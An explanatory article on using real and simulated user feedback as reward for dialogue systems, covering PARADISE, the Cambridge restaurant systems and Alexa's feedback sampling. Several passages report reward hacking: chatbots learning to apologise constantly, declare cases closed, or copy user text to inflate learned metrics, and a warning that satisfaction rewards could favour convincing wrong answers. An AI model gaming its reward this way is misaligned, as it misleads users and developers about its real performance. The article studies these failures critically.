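# Simulated and real user feedback as reward in deployed conversational systems

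## What feedback and reward mean in a deployed conversational system

A conversational system is a program that people talk or write to in ordinary language. Examples include the telephone timetable services of the 1990s, voice assistants, customer-service chatbots and the coding agents of 2026. The companies that run these systems want to know about *user satisfaction*, which is how well users think a conversation served them. Many companies also use what they learn to train the systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different behaviour and learns to do more of whatever gets a higher score. This score is called the *reward*, and it may apply to a single response or to a whole conversation.

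Only users can report their own satisfaction, but Li, Park and colleagues point out in *DEUS* (2021) that asking for feedback may annoy them and spoil the experience the company wanted to measure. Developers therefore estimate satisfaction from what users do, whether the task was completed, or how a program that simulates the user reacts. These signals are easy to collect, but they may not measure satisfaction.

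### One conversation and its signals

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's chatbot that a lamp arrived with a cracked base. The chatbot asks for the order number, and the customer gives it. The chatbot then requests a photograph and offers a refund or a replacement, and the customer picks the replacement. In its sixth reply, the chatbot asks for the order number again. The customer answers "I already gave you that" and pastes it in again. By the tenth reply the chatbot has booked a new lamp, and the customer closes the window and leaves 2 stars out of 5. Two days later, the customer returns to the chat.

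| Signal | What the shop could record | Kind of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of each reply | Thumbs down on the sixth reply, nothing on the others | Explicit, turn-level |
| Final rating | 2 out of 5 | Explicit, end-of-session |
| Next message | "I already gave you that" | Implicit, turn-level |
| Task success | Yes, the replacement is booked | Rule check, no user judgment |
| Return visit | Yes, after two days | Implicit, whole conversation |
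| Simulated user's score | 4 out of 5 | Judgment by a program |

*Explicit feedback* is a judgment the user gives deliberately. *Implicit feedback* is a judgment inferred from the user's behaviour. Either can concern one response (*turn-level feedback*) or the whole conversation, as an *end-of-session rating* does. *Task success* is whether the system reached a predefined outcome, as determined by a rule rather than the user's opinion. A *simulated user* is a program that plays the customer and may also give a score.

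The signals conflict, since the task-success rule gives this conversation a perfect score but the customer disliked it. The customer's return visit could reflect loyalty or a second cracked lamp that needed replacing. The simulated user may have overlooked the repeated question because typing an order number twice takes a program no effort.

Getting the 2-star rating at all was also lucky, since most customers leave none. *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (Walker, Harmon and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 20% of users left a rating after talking to the socialbots of the Alexa Prize, Amazon's university competition. A low response rate would do little harm if the people who answer resembled those who don't. But suppose 800 of the shop's 1,000 customers are content and 200 are not, and that 10% of the content customers answer the survey, compared with 40% of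 the others. The shop receives 80 good answers and 80 bad ones, and concludes that half its customers are unhappy when only a fifth are. This error is called *nonresponse bias*. Surveying ten times as many customers would not correct it, because at the same response rates half the answers would still be bad.

### From signal to reward

The simplest way to turn a signal into a reward is to use it unchanged. Li and colleagues trained one simulated assistant with a large positive reward for a successful dialogue, an equally large negative reward for a failure, and a small penalty for every turn before the end, to encourage short conversations. If the penalty per turn were too large relative to the other rewards, a quick failure would receive a higher total reward than a slow success.

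A conversation has a direct reward only if it contains a usable signal. To score the rest, developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict users' ratings from the text of the responses they rated. Developers then use its predictions in place of the missing ratings, so a few thousand ratings can yield millions of scores. These scores reproduce any flaws in the ratings, including nonresponse bias, and add the model's own prediction errors.

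Training the shop's chatbot on a number, unlike only measuring it, changes how the chatbot behaves. The chatbot shifts toward any behaviour that raises the number, including behaviour that never appeared in the original data. For example, customers who receive an apology may tend to give higher ratings. Even if that is true of the current chatbot, a reward based on it would produce a chatbot that apologises in every reply. Raising the reward in a way that does not serve its purpose is called *reward hacking*, and it has occurred in commercial products, in chatbots at Meta and OpenAI and in Cursor's coding agent.

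### Credit assignment

The customer's 2-star rating covers ten replies, only one of which caused the problem. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding how much of the reward each reply should get.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, runs the same request several times and scores each run against the others. Repeating a request is easy with a simulated user. If four runs earn 2, 2, 4 and 4 stars, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so a 2-star conversation scores (2 − 3)/1 = −1. Every reply in that conversation receives the −1. If the conversation has ten replies and only one is bad, training discourages the nine good replies as strongly as the bad one.

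Ratings from many conversations can show which reply is at fault. Suppose the repeated question occurs in one conversation out of ten and lowers the rating from 4 to 2, so that the mean is 3.8. The chatbot's greeting opens every conversation, so it is followed by a rating 0.2 above the mean nine times for each time the rating is 1.8 below, which averages to zero. The repeated question is followed by a rating 1.8 below the mean every time. This method takes a lot of data. If a fifth of customers leave a rating, 1,000 conversations contain about 20 rated examples of this fault, and a real chatbot has many faults at once. Developers also can't simply rerun the conversation from each reply onward to see which one mattered, because *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, notes that the number of runs would grow exponentially with the length of the dialogue.

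The customer's next message can help score individual replies, since it directly follows the reply that prompted it. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) score a user's reaction as +1 if the user confirms something or supplies what the system asked for, 0 if the reaction is vague, and −1 if the user asks for clarification, objects or changes their mind. They normalise reactions at the same point across the parallel runs and add the result, weighted by at most one half, to the score for the final outcome. Their outcome score came from a rule check, but the same calculation works with star ratings. If the sixth reply drew a −1 in the lamp conversation and a +1 in the other three runs, the normalised reaction is −1.73. With a weight of one half, the sixth reply then scores −1 − 0.87 = −1.87. Replies that drew the same reaction in all four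 runs stay at −1. A reply rises to −0.13 if it was the only one of the four to draw a good reaction.

With this change, the average score over nine customer-service test sets rose by 5.91 percentage points for a smaller model and 10.22 for a larger one. Most of the gain came from the telecom tests. The smaller model's gain on those tests disappeared when the researchers randomised the sign of the reactions, which suggests that it depended on the content of the reactions. But the reactions came from a simulated user, and the simulator supplied a private label for each one. *EIBench* (2026) likewise takes its turn-by-turn reward from a simulator that updates the user's emotional state after every reply. Real customers don't supply labels, so someone has to infer them from the text.

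### PARADISE

How to weigh one signal against another was already a problem in the 1990s. Researchers had compared two telephone agents for train times. One confirmed each item explicitly, succeeded more often and took about twice as long; nobody could tell whether the extra success was worth the extra time. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed to let users' satisfaction ratings settle the exchange rate. Their formula is

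Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns or of utterances that repair misunderstandings. The weights α and wᵢ set how much each factor counts, and Σ adds up the weighted costs. N puts κ and the costs on one scale by subtracting each measure's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The evaluator collects conversations with satisfaction surveys and uses linear regression to find the weights that best predict the survey scores.

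Kappa is agreement corrected for chance. It is defined as κ = (P(A) − P(E))/(1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of items the system got right and P(E) is the share it would get right by chance. Suppose the shop's chatbot sorts requests into four equally common types and gets 85% right. Chance would give 25%, so κ = (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.80. With only two equally common types, chance would give 50%, and the same 85% would give a κ of 0.70.

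The worked example in the 1997 paper gives κ a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. We can apply these weights to a set of chatbots whose κ averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and whose repairs average 4 per conversation with a standard deviation of 2. A chatbot with κ = 0.80 and 5 repairs scores 0.40 × 1 − 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.01. Another with κ = 0.65 and 2 repairs scores 0.40 × (−0.5) − 0.78 × (−1) = 0.58. The second chatbot is less successful at the task but scores higher because its conversations need fewer repairs.

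Those weights came from hypothetical data, in which the two factors explained 92% of the variance in satisfaction. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports that with real callers to TOOT, a train-information system, speech recognition, task success and elapsed time explained 55%. Walker and colleagues urged caution about applying a fitted function to other systems or tasks.

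Once the weights are known, the formula can estimate satisfaction without a user survey, so it serves as an early reward model. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used it this way for ELVIS, an AT&T system of the late 1990s that read people their email over the telephone. The formula was based on 219 calls and explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction. The learning algorithm used its value at the end of each call as the reward and passed that reward back to earlier choices, such as whether to lead the caller step by step. Six new users then made 18 calls to the trained version. Their mean satisfaction was 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.5 in the training calls, although the new calls took longer. Walker observes that training with task completion as the reward would have found no difference between the strategies,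 because callers could finish the task with any of them.

The ELVIS function gave a positive weight to rejections, the moments when the system told callers that it had not understood them. In a regression this is odd but harmless, and probably a by-product of overlap with the measure of speech recognition. As a reward, it could favour a system that rejects more of what callers say. Walker had kept the handling of rejections fixed, so ELVIS could do little to raise its reward this way.

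In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) applied PARADISE to dialogues in which programmers used GitHub's Copilot to judge whether a medical-records program met requirements from US health-privacy law. The programmers rated Copilot's answers above 3.2 out of 4, but measured against experts' answers, it scored between 0.20 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Brevity and initiative predicted satisfaction, but task success dropped out of the fitted function. With 32 dialogues, this is weak evidence that correctness does not matter to users. The researchers' warning holds regardless: they advise against training an agent on the function because they expect the result to be wrong answers that convince more people.

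### Three tests of a proxy metric

A *proxy metric* is an easily recorded quantity used in place of user satisfaction. It can be good for one purpose and useless for another, so it needs three separate tests.

The conversation-level test is whether the metric matches satisfaction with individual conversations or replies. Language models that grade replies do badly on this test. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, compared such grades with the ratings that 90 users had given to 6,474 replies in their own conversations. The correlations were between 0.13 and 0.21, and reached 0.36 when the grader also had a summary of the user's earlier ratings. This is partly because the same reply can please one person and disappoint another.

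A metric passes the system-ranking test if it puts systems in the right order on average. This is what matters in an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to versions of a system and compares the results. A metric can pass this test even if it fails the conversation-level one. Suppose each version of the shop's chatbot handles 10,000 conversations, and the shop counts those in which the customer never has to rephrase a request. This happens with 60% of satisfied customers and 40% of dissatisfied ones.

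| Version | Satisfied customers | Conversations without rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| New | 7,000 | 5,400 |
| New, after training against rephrasing | 4,000 | 9,000 |

The metric is nearly worthless for judging a single conversation with the new version. Guessing "satisfied" whenever the user didn't rephrase is right 60% of the time, less often than guessing "satisfied" every time, which is right 70% of the time. But the individual errors cancel out across conversations, so the metric correctly ranks the new version above the old one. The gap of 400 conversations is far larger than the 70 or so that chance would typically produce.

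They cancel only because the 60% and 40% hold for both versions. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, cites the opposite case from online retail: people who click more also buy more, but adding click-bait raises clicks and lowers purchases. Clicks then predict purchases across individuals but rank the two versions in the wrong order. Companies can look for such reversals in their records of past A/B tests, and *PROXIMA* (2026) adds that a reliable proxy should lead to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome in every group of users. This is difficult to check because measured effects can be mostly noise. In Provenzano's archive of 262 experiments at the retailer Zalando, only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects on the long-term metric was real, and the rest was sampling error.

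The training test is whether the metric still tracks satisfaction after a system has learned to raise the metric. In the last row of the table, the chatbot has learned to end its replies by declaring the case closed. Now 90% of customers stop without rephrasing, whether or not they are satisfied, and the metric reaches its best value when the fewest customers are satisfied.

USR is an automatic metric for the quality of chatbot replies. In *USR* (2020), its scores correlated moderately with human judgments of single replies, at about 0.4, and it ranked whole systems exactly as humans did on both datasets. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022) then used USR and several similar metrics as rewards for a chatbot. The chatbot learned to repeat the conversation, give one fixed reply to everything, or fill a template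 with the user's words. Most of the metrics scored these replies higher than human ones. USR's combined score was more robust than its components to the strategies found in training, but copied text could still outscore human replies, with 9.4 against 7.9 on one dataset. The earlier comparisons with human judgments hadn't revealed this weakness because none of the systems in them had been rewarded for copying.

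## Simulated and human callers in the Cambridge dialogue systems

Between about 2007 and 2018, a group at the University of Cambridge built telephone systems that helped callers find somewhere to eat or drink. The speech recogniser got between a fifth and more than half of the words wrong, depending on the trial. At every turn the system therefore had to choose whether to ask for more information, confirm what it had heard or recommend a place. The group used reinforcement learning to improve the *policy*, the rule for making this choice.

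The group trained its policies on simulated users and on *paid users*, people hired to phone the system with a task the researchers had set. *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term *real users* for people who personally need what the system offers. In its example, a caller asks for Eritrean food and the system confirms "any kind of food". A paid user says yes, because the pay is the same whichever restaurant comes up and agreeing ends the call sooner, while a real user objects and explains what Eritrean food is like.

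### What a policy cost to train

An untrained policy acts at random and improves slowly. Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues estimated in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011) that conventional learning methods needed about 100,000 conversations to train a system of this kind.

Hiring people to make the calls was slow. Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues, in *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, compared two ways of recruiting callers. Finding 17 people around Cambridge took several weeks, and each supervised call cost $0.80. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, cost $0.20 a call and together made about 120 calls a day. At that pace, 100,000 calls for one policy would have taken more than two years and cost $20,000. Real customers would have cost nothing to hire, but they would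 have had to put up with poor early calls. When Gašić and colleagues let paid users talk to a random policy, only 36% reported success.

A simulated user can hold thousands of conversations without pay or complaint. Building one was expensive, though: the Cambridge simulator took several person-years.

### A goal and an agenda

Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced the design of that simulator in 2007, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models decision-making when the true situation, here what the caller wants, is uncertain.) The simulator and the dialogue system exchanged coded messages, such as "inform: area = central", instead of speech. In later experiments, the group corrupted some of these messages to imitate speech recognition errors.

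Each simulated user starts with a random *goal* made up of constraints and requests. The constraints describe the place the user wants, for example a bar in the centre that serves beer. The requests list what the user wants to find out about it, such as its name, address and telephone number. The simulator turns each constraint and request into a message and stacks the messages in an *agenda*, with a goodbye at the bottom. At every turn it sends a small random number of messages from the top of the stack.

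The system's replies change the agenda. In the researchers' example, the simulator asks for a bar that serves beer, which takes two messages off the agenda. The system replies that it will look for a wine bar and asks about the price range. The simulator adds "cheap" to the agenda and puts a correction about the drink on top, so the correction goes out first. The system then asks whether beer is right, and the simulator sends three messages together: yes, cheap, and central. When the system names a bar and its street, the simulator deletes the requests for a name and address, asks for the telephone number, and says goodbye.

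Schatzmann and colleagues chose the probabilities by hand, so they needed no recorded conversations, which a new system doesn't have. Performance levelled off after about 25,000 simulated conversations. They then gave set tasks to 40 people, and the trained system recommended a suitable place in 145 of 160 conversations. The test was lenient because the system didn't have to supply the address or telephone number.

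The coded messages were the design's main limitation. By 2021, Tseng, Dai and colleagues had trained a simulator that wrote its own sentences (*Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*), and simulators built on large language models now do this routinely.

### Twenty points for success

The usual reward in the Cambridge experiments was

R = 20·S − N

where S is 1 if the conversation succeeded and 0 if it failed, and N is the number of turns. A success in 6 turns earns 14 points, a success in 12 turns earns 8, and a failure in 6 turns earns −6.

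Suppose one policy recommends a restaurant as soon as it can. Its calls last 6 turns and 75% succeed, so its average reward is 20 × 0.75 − 6 = 9. Another policy asks callers to confirm their requests first. Its calls last 8 turns and 90% succeed, so its average reward is 20 × 0.90 − 8 = 10. The second policy scores higher because its two extra turns subtract 2 points, which a gain of 10 percentage points in success would offset, and its success rate is 15 points higher. With a success bonus of 10 instead of 20, the averages would be 1.5 and 1, and the first policy would score higher.

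PARADISE was designed to find this exchange rate from satisfaction surveys. The Cambridge group chose one instead, and Schatzmann and colleagues called their reward function arbitrary. But in 2021 Tseng and colleagues still described a success reward with a small penalty per turn as common practice.

### When callers misreport success

The formula depends on whether the conversation succeeded. This is easy to check with a simulated user, because the program generated the goal. With a paid user, researchers can compare what the system provided with the task they assigned. They have no such goal to check against for a real caller, so the only direct way to find out whether the call succeeded is to ask the caller.

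Even paid callers often disagreed with the check about whether a call had succeeded. In 403 Mechanical Turk calls to one version of the system, Jurčíček and colleagues found that workers reported success 64% of the time, while the check against their assigned tasks gave 29%. Part of the gap came from callers who forgot part of the task, such as asking for the postcode. A fairer check, based on what callers had asked for, gave 45%. The rest of the gap came from callers who overrated their calls. When the researchers inspected 30 calls, they found that every reported failure was real, but many calls reported as successes had failed.

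In 2011, Gašić and colleagues trained a dialogue policy on calls from people. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that needs far fewer examples because it estimates the value of an action from what happened in similar situations. Over 24 days, 252 Mechanical Turk workers made 2,960 calls, pressing 1 at the end if they believed they had succeeded and 0 otherwise. After 680 calls, the policy's performance did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained on the simulator. With further training, its success rate fluctuated instead of settling.

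The ratings had become less informative as the system improved:

| Policy | Completed tasks rated a success | Uncompleted tasks rated a success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 26% |
| Learning from paid users | 94% | 57% |
| Trained on the simulator | 94% | 68% |

The researchers' explanation is that failure is obvious when a system behaves erratically but easy to miss when it behaves sensibly. At the rates in the middle row, a completed task earns an average bonus of 20 × 0.94 = 18.8 points and an uncompleted one earns 20 × 0.57 = 11.4. Completing the task therefore adds 7.4 points instead of 20, while each turn still subtracts one. An extra question now has to raise the completion rate by about 14 percentage points, up from 5, to offset the turn it adds, so the reward favours a hastier policy than the researchers intended.

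In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013), Gašić, Breslin and colleagues responded by training a policy only on the 1,081 of 1,274 calls where the worker's rating agreed with the check. Learning was now smooth. In a test with other paid calls, the policy succeeded 96.8% of the time, compared with 93.5% for a policy trained on 10,000 simulated conversations and 91.2% for one trained on 100,000. The difference between the two simulator-trained policies could be due to chance, but the researchers suspected that the longer training had fitted the policy too closely to the simulator's behaviour.

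This filter works only when the researchers have set the task, so it doesn't help with real callers, whose ratings may be wrong for other reasons. Su, Gašić and Young (2018) suggest in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* that paid users worry that a bad report will affect their pay, while real users may be too polite to give one or may hang up as soon as they have what they need.

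### Asking only when the estimate is uncertain

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tried to reduce both the number of questions and the damage from wrong answers. Their system trained a reward model alongside the policy and asked for an end-of-session rating only when the model was unsure. After each call it worked as follows:

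1. The system describes every turn with 74 numbers, which cover what the caller probably meant, what the system did and how long the call had lasted.
2. A neural network compresses the call, whatever its length, into 64 numbers. The researchers had trained this network on 8,565 earlier calls from paid users. It needed no ratings, because its training task was to reconstruct the call from the compressed version.
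3. The reward model compares these 64 numbers with those of calls that already have ratings, and estimates the probability that this caller would report success.
4. If the probability is between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asks whether the caller found all the information they wanted. The answer decides the 20-point bonus, and the call joins the rated examples.
5. If the probability is outside that range, the system doesn't ask. It awards the bonus if the model predicts success and withholds it if the model predicts failure.
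6. The policy learns from the resulting reward before the next call.

The probability depends on how familiar the call is as well as on how good it looks. The model first gives the call a score with mean μ and variance σ², then computes

p = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Take two calls with the same mean score of 1.5. If the first resembles many rated calls and σ is 0.5, p is 0.91 and the system doesn't ask. If the second is unlike anything rated so far and σ is 2, p is 0.75 and the system does. At the start every call is unfamiliar, so the researchers made the system ask after nearly all of them and narrowed the range over the first 50. The model also assumes that some ratings are wrong, which keeps one careless answer from outweighing many similar calls.

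Three policies each learned from 850 Mechanical Turk calls, 2,550 in all. The system used 454 caller ratings, about 150 per policy, and did without ratings for the other 82% of calls. Over the last 350 calls, 90.9% of callers reported success, compared with 87.1% for a policy trained on every caller's rating. The difference was statistically significant, and Su and colleagues attribute it to the system's allowance for wrong answers from callers.

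The reward model was much better at recognising success than failure. In the 2,096 calls where it relied on its own estimate, callers reported 204 failures, and the model classified nearly half of these as successes. Asking more selectively can't easily correct this error, because a failed call that closely resembles earlier successes gets a confident estimate and the system never asks about it.

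The researchers know of these errors only because they collected a rating after every call, even when the system did not need one. The experiment measured how many ratings the training could do without. It did not test whether callers prefer a system that asks less often, or whether real callers would answer when asked. Amazon later had to limit the questions it asked real Alexa users.

A system could also avoid asking callers for feedback by learning to recognise success from simulated conversations, where the outcome is known. Su and colleagues trained such a model on 1,000 simulated conversations. Between the 400th and 500th calls, 89.0% of callers reported success with the policy it trained, compared with 91.7% for the system that asked selectively, a difference that could be due to chance. But Su, Gašić and Young observed that most failed simulations ran to the limit of 30 turns, while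 human callers hung up when they lost patience. A model that has learned to associate failure with very long calls may not recognise it when a caller gives up after four turns.

### Satisfaction as the reward

All these rewards treated a smooth call and a frustrating one alike if both succeeded in the same number of turns. *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) replaced task success with an estimate of satisfaction called *Interaction Quality*. Experts assign this score, from 1 to 5, by judging a recorded call up to a given turn. The researchers preferred experts because callers' own ratings vary widely.

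The recordings were 200 calls to Let's Go, a telephone service for bus times. The callers were real users who needed a bus, but the scores came from three experts, who each scored 4,885 turns. The researchers took the median score for each turn and trained a model to predict it from 16 measurements that did not depend on what the call was about, such as the recogniser's confidence and how often the system had repeated a question.

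Averaged across the score levels, the model scored 55% of turns correctly, compared with 20% for guessing and 69% for human experts. It was within one point 89% of the time. These figures were too favourable because parts of the same call could appear in both the training and the test data. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) rebuilt the model and tested it on calls that were not in the training data, where it scored 44% correctly and was within one point 86% of the time.

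With IQ as the predicted score at the end of the call, the reward was

R = 5·(IQ − 1) − N

so the best score is worth 20 points, as success was before. In one call to a policy trained on task success, the system greeted the caller twice and asked about the price range three times in a row before it found a restaurant. The call took seven turns and succeeded, which earns 20 − 7 = 13 points under the old reward. The model gave it an IQ of 1, so under the new reward it earns −7.

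Ultes and colleagues first compared the two rewards on simulated users who were looking for restaurants, hotels, laptops or televisions. The model had learned only from bus calls, and the researchers did not retrain it. With errors in 15% of the simulated user's messages, the results were:

| Domain | Task success, success reward | Task success, IQ reward | Mean IQ, success reward | Mean IQ, IQ reward |
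|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 86% | 85% | 3.51 | 3.76 |
| Cambridge hotels | 79% | 66% | 2.69 | 3.21 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 58% | 65% | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco hotels | 71% | 67% | 2.61 | 3.07 |
| Laptops | 59% | 63% | 2.12 | 2.97 |
| Televisions | 85% | 78% | 2.85 | 3.44 |

Across these six domains and three error rates, the IQ reward produced a higher mean IQ in all 18 comparisons. This is weak evidence of greater satisfaction, because the same model supplied both the reward and the final score, and simulated users have no satisfaction to check the score against. The success rates are more informative, since the model received no information about the callers' goals. The IQ reward usually achieved success rates close to those of the success reward, though four of the 18 were significantly lower and none was significantly higher. The transfer from buses to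 other subjects therefore worked, with some loss in task success.

The researchers then trained two policies with each of three rewards, using calls from Mechanical Turk workers looking for Cambridge restaurants. The first reward used task success, counting only calls where the worker and the check agreed. The second used the predicted IQ, and the third used the worker's own satisfaction on a six-point scale, converted to points in the same way as IQ. All three produced similar success rates. Workers were slightly more satisfied with the IQ policies than with the success policies, and slightly more satisfied again with the policies trained on workers' own ratings. With only two policies per reward, these small differences could easily be due to chance.

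Asking callers directly was thus at least as good as predicting how experts would rate the call. But the paid users had agreed to rate their calls, and the predicted score was meant for callers who hadn't.

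## Alexa asking users "Did I answer your question?"

*Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020), by Park, Yuan and colleagues at Amazon, describes asking users of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, about single replies. These users wanted the answers for themselves and were not hired to judge them. In the paper's example, a user asks when it will stop raining in New York. Alexa replies that intermittent rain is possible throughout the day, then asks "Did I answer your question?" The user says yes, and Alexa thanks them for the feedback.

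Amazon also had trained annotators judge from a request and Alexa's reply whether the user was satisfied. They couldn't cover the tens of thousands of *skills*, the voice apps that outside developers build for Alexa, and they often had to guess what the user had wanted. Asking the user avoids that guesswork, and the user can answer in one word.

Park and colleagues needed the answers mainly to monitor Alexa and compare versions of it, because broader measures such as monthly active users changed too slowly. The same kind of estimate could also be used for training, and they cite earlier work in which Alexa learned from an automatic satisfaction estimate to correct its own speech-recognition and language errors.

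### One request in 10,000

The researchers let Alexa ask the question only after 43 kinds of request, called *intents*, and sampled 0.01% of Alexa's traffic. At that rate, a customer who makes 30 eligible requests a week would hear the question about once every six years. The researchers collected 1.3 million pieces of feedback, which implies traffic of about 13 billion requests. They had 500,000 annotated turns, and they describe annotation as slower and more expensive than collecting feedback.

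The Cambridge system of Su and colleagues asked fewer questions by asking only when its estimate was uncertain. Amazon had so many users that it could ask about a tiny fraction of requests and still get more answers than it had annotations. A small company could not do the same, because sampling 0.01% of 100,000 monthly requests would produce only ten questions.

### Turns without a question

Alexa could ask for feedback only after it had finished a reply. It didn't ask if the user had cut in or told it to stop, because the question would have been unnatural. It also didn't ask after it had apologised for being unable to help or had failed to respond. Park and colleagues note that interruptions and early stops are strongly associated with dissatisfaction, so the feedback leaves out many of the worst turns.

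An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose Alexa handles 100 requests, and 80 of the users are satisfied:

| What happens | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts or says stop | 5 | 10 |
| Alexa apologises or doesn't respond | 0 | 4 |
| Alexa finishes its reply and can ask | 75 | 6 |

Alexa can ask the question after 81 of the 100 turns. Even if it asks every time and everyone answers truthfully, 75 of the 81 users say yes, so satisfaction appears to be 93% when it is really 80%. Asking more politely or more often would not help, because 14 of the 20 dissatisfied users never hear the question.

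The error can also change size when the system changes. Suppose a new version of Alexa gives longer replies, and the six dissatisfied users who used to wait for the end now interrupt. Twenty users are still dissatisfied, but all 75 answers are now yes, so measured satisfaction rises to 100%. A company that used this number as a reward would train Alexa to make dissatisfied users interrupt.

To account for the gap in their test data, Park and colleagues divided Alexa's traffic into segments. They used users' yes-or-no answers where Alexa could get them and filled in the rest with annotators' judgments in the right proportions. In the example, annotators who correctly judged all 19 turns without a question would add 5 satisfied and 14 dissatisfied users, bringing the total back to 80%. But the correction relies on annotators for most of the dissatisfied users.

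Dissatisfied users may also make fewer requests afterwards. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), an observational study at Apple, found that unhelpful replies led people to delay or reduce their use of an assistant. A sample of requests therefore overrepresents the people an assistant serves well, even if Alexa asks for feedback after every turn.

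### How far annotators agreed with users

To check users' answers, Park and colleagues had annotators judge 7,447 turns from the feedback data. In 36.5% of these, the user had not answered yes or no. The largest group had said nothing, and the researchers report that most of these silent users were satisfied. After the researchers excluded all turns without a yes or no, annotators and users agreed on 97.4% of the remaining 4,729 (κ = 0.79).

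These two figures make it possible to estimate how many users said no, which the researchers do not report. In the formula for κ, an actual agreement P(A) of 0.974 and a κ of 0.788 give a chance agreement P(E) of about 0.88. Chance agreement is that high only when nearly all the judgments are the same. If users and annotators each judged a share q of the turns unsatisfactory, they would agree by chance with probability

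P(E) = q² + (1 − q)²

which gives q ≈ 6.6%, or about 310 of the 4,729 turns. If the two shares were not equal, the proportion of users who said no could be anywhere between about 5% and 8%.

A rule that called every turn satisfactory would therefore have agreed with users about 93% of the time without finding a single bad turn. The annotators did much better than this rule, which is why κ is well above zero, but they were less reliable on bad turns than their 97.4% overall agreement suggests. They disagreed with users on about 123 turns. If those disagreements were split equally in both directions, the annotators saw nothing wrong in about 62 turns where the user said no, which is one complaint in five.

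Alexa never asked users about turns they had interrupted, so the comparison also can't show how well annotators judge those turns. Yet Amazon had only annotators to rely on for them.

The users who gave no answer add another uncertainty. "Most" of them were satisfied, compared with about 93% of those who answered. If "most" means 80%, for example, leaving them out would make Alexa look better than it was.

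Agreement also doesn't show that Alexa's replies were correct. Alexa asks for feedback seconds after replying, so the feedback measures whether the reply sounded like an answer. In the New York example, neither the user nor an annotator can know yet whether the forecast is right.

### From answers to estimates

Since Alexa asked after so few requests, Park and colleagues built a system to estimate satisfaction with the rest. It tries three sources in order:

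1. If the user answered yes or no, the system uses the answer.
2. Otherwise, if Alexa could have asked about this kind of request, a *feedback model* predicts what the user would have said. The system accepts the prediction if the model is confident enough.
3. In all other cases, an *annotation model* predicts what a trained annotator would have said.

Both models have the same design and take as input the words of the request and reply, details such as the time and the type of device, and the turns before and after. The later turns matter because users often rephrase a request that failed. For the feedback model, the researchers deleted Alexa's feedback question and the user's answer from the training conversations, so that the model learned from evidence that is also present when Alexa doesn't ask.

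They measured how well the system found unsatisfactory turns. *Recall* is the share of unsatisfactory turns that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged turns that are unsatisfactory.

| Sources used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation model only | 77.2% | 46.6% |
| Direct answers and annotation model | 77.2% | 46.6% |
| Direct answers, feedback model and annotation model | 80.6% | 59.9% |

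Park and colleagues report that the full system improved precision by 4.4% and recall by 28.7% over the annotation model alone. These are relative gains. In absolute terms, precision rose by 3.4 percentage points and recall by 13.3. Out of 1,000 unsatisfactory turns, the full system found 599 and the annotation model alone found 466.

The direct answers made almost no difference by themselves, because they replaced only one prediction in 10,000. They were useful for training the feedback model, which could then score requests where users hadn't answered the question. In a calculation that assumed direct answers for 10% of the feedback-eligible turns, recall rose from 59.9% to 62.7%. A thousand times as many answers would add less than 3 points, while the feedback model had added 13. This is a good argument for asking rarely, whether or not questions annoy people, although the calculation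 leaves out any improvement from training the model on the extra answers.

The test somewhat favoured the feedback model. Where Alexa could ask, the researchers treated the user's answer as the truth, and they had trained the feedback model on the same kind of answer. They had trained the annotation model on judgments from a different group of people. If users' answers are the right standard, the gain is real, but it comes from the kinds of turn Alexa could ask about. The annotation model was still needed for turns that users had cut short.

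Park and colleagues suggest adding evidence specific to each skill, but leave this for later work. A request could count as successful if the music plays for 30 seconds, the driver keeps the route for 15 seconds, or nobody cancels the ticket booking within 5 minutes. These rules would require no effort from users, but they are proxy metrics and would need testing against what users think.

### Evidence on annoyance

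Park and colleagues kept the rate low because they believed frequent questions cause "significant friction", but they did not measure this friction. The same belief appears in *DEUS* and in Amazon's *Gathering feedback* (2023), which advises developers to ask only occasionally. The technology site 9to5Google called it disruptive when Google Home asked for a spoken rating from 1 to 5 after a command, but it also gave no data on how users reacted.

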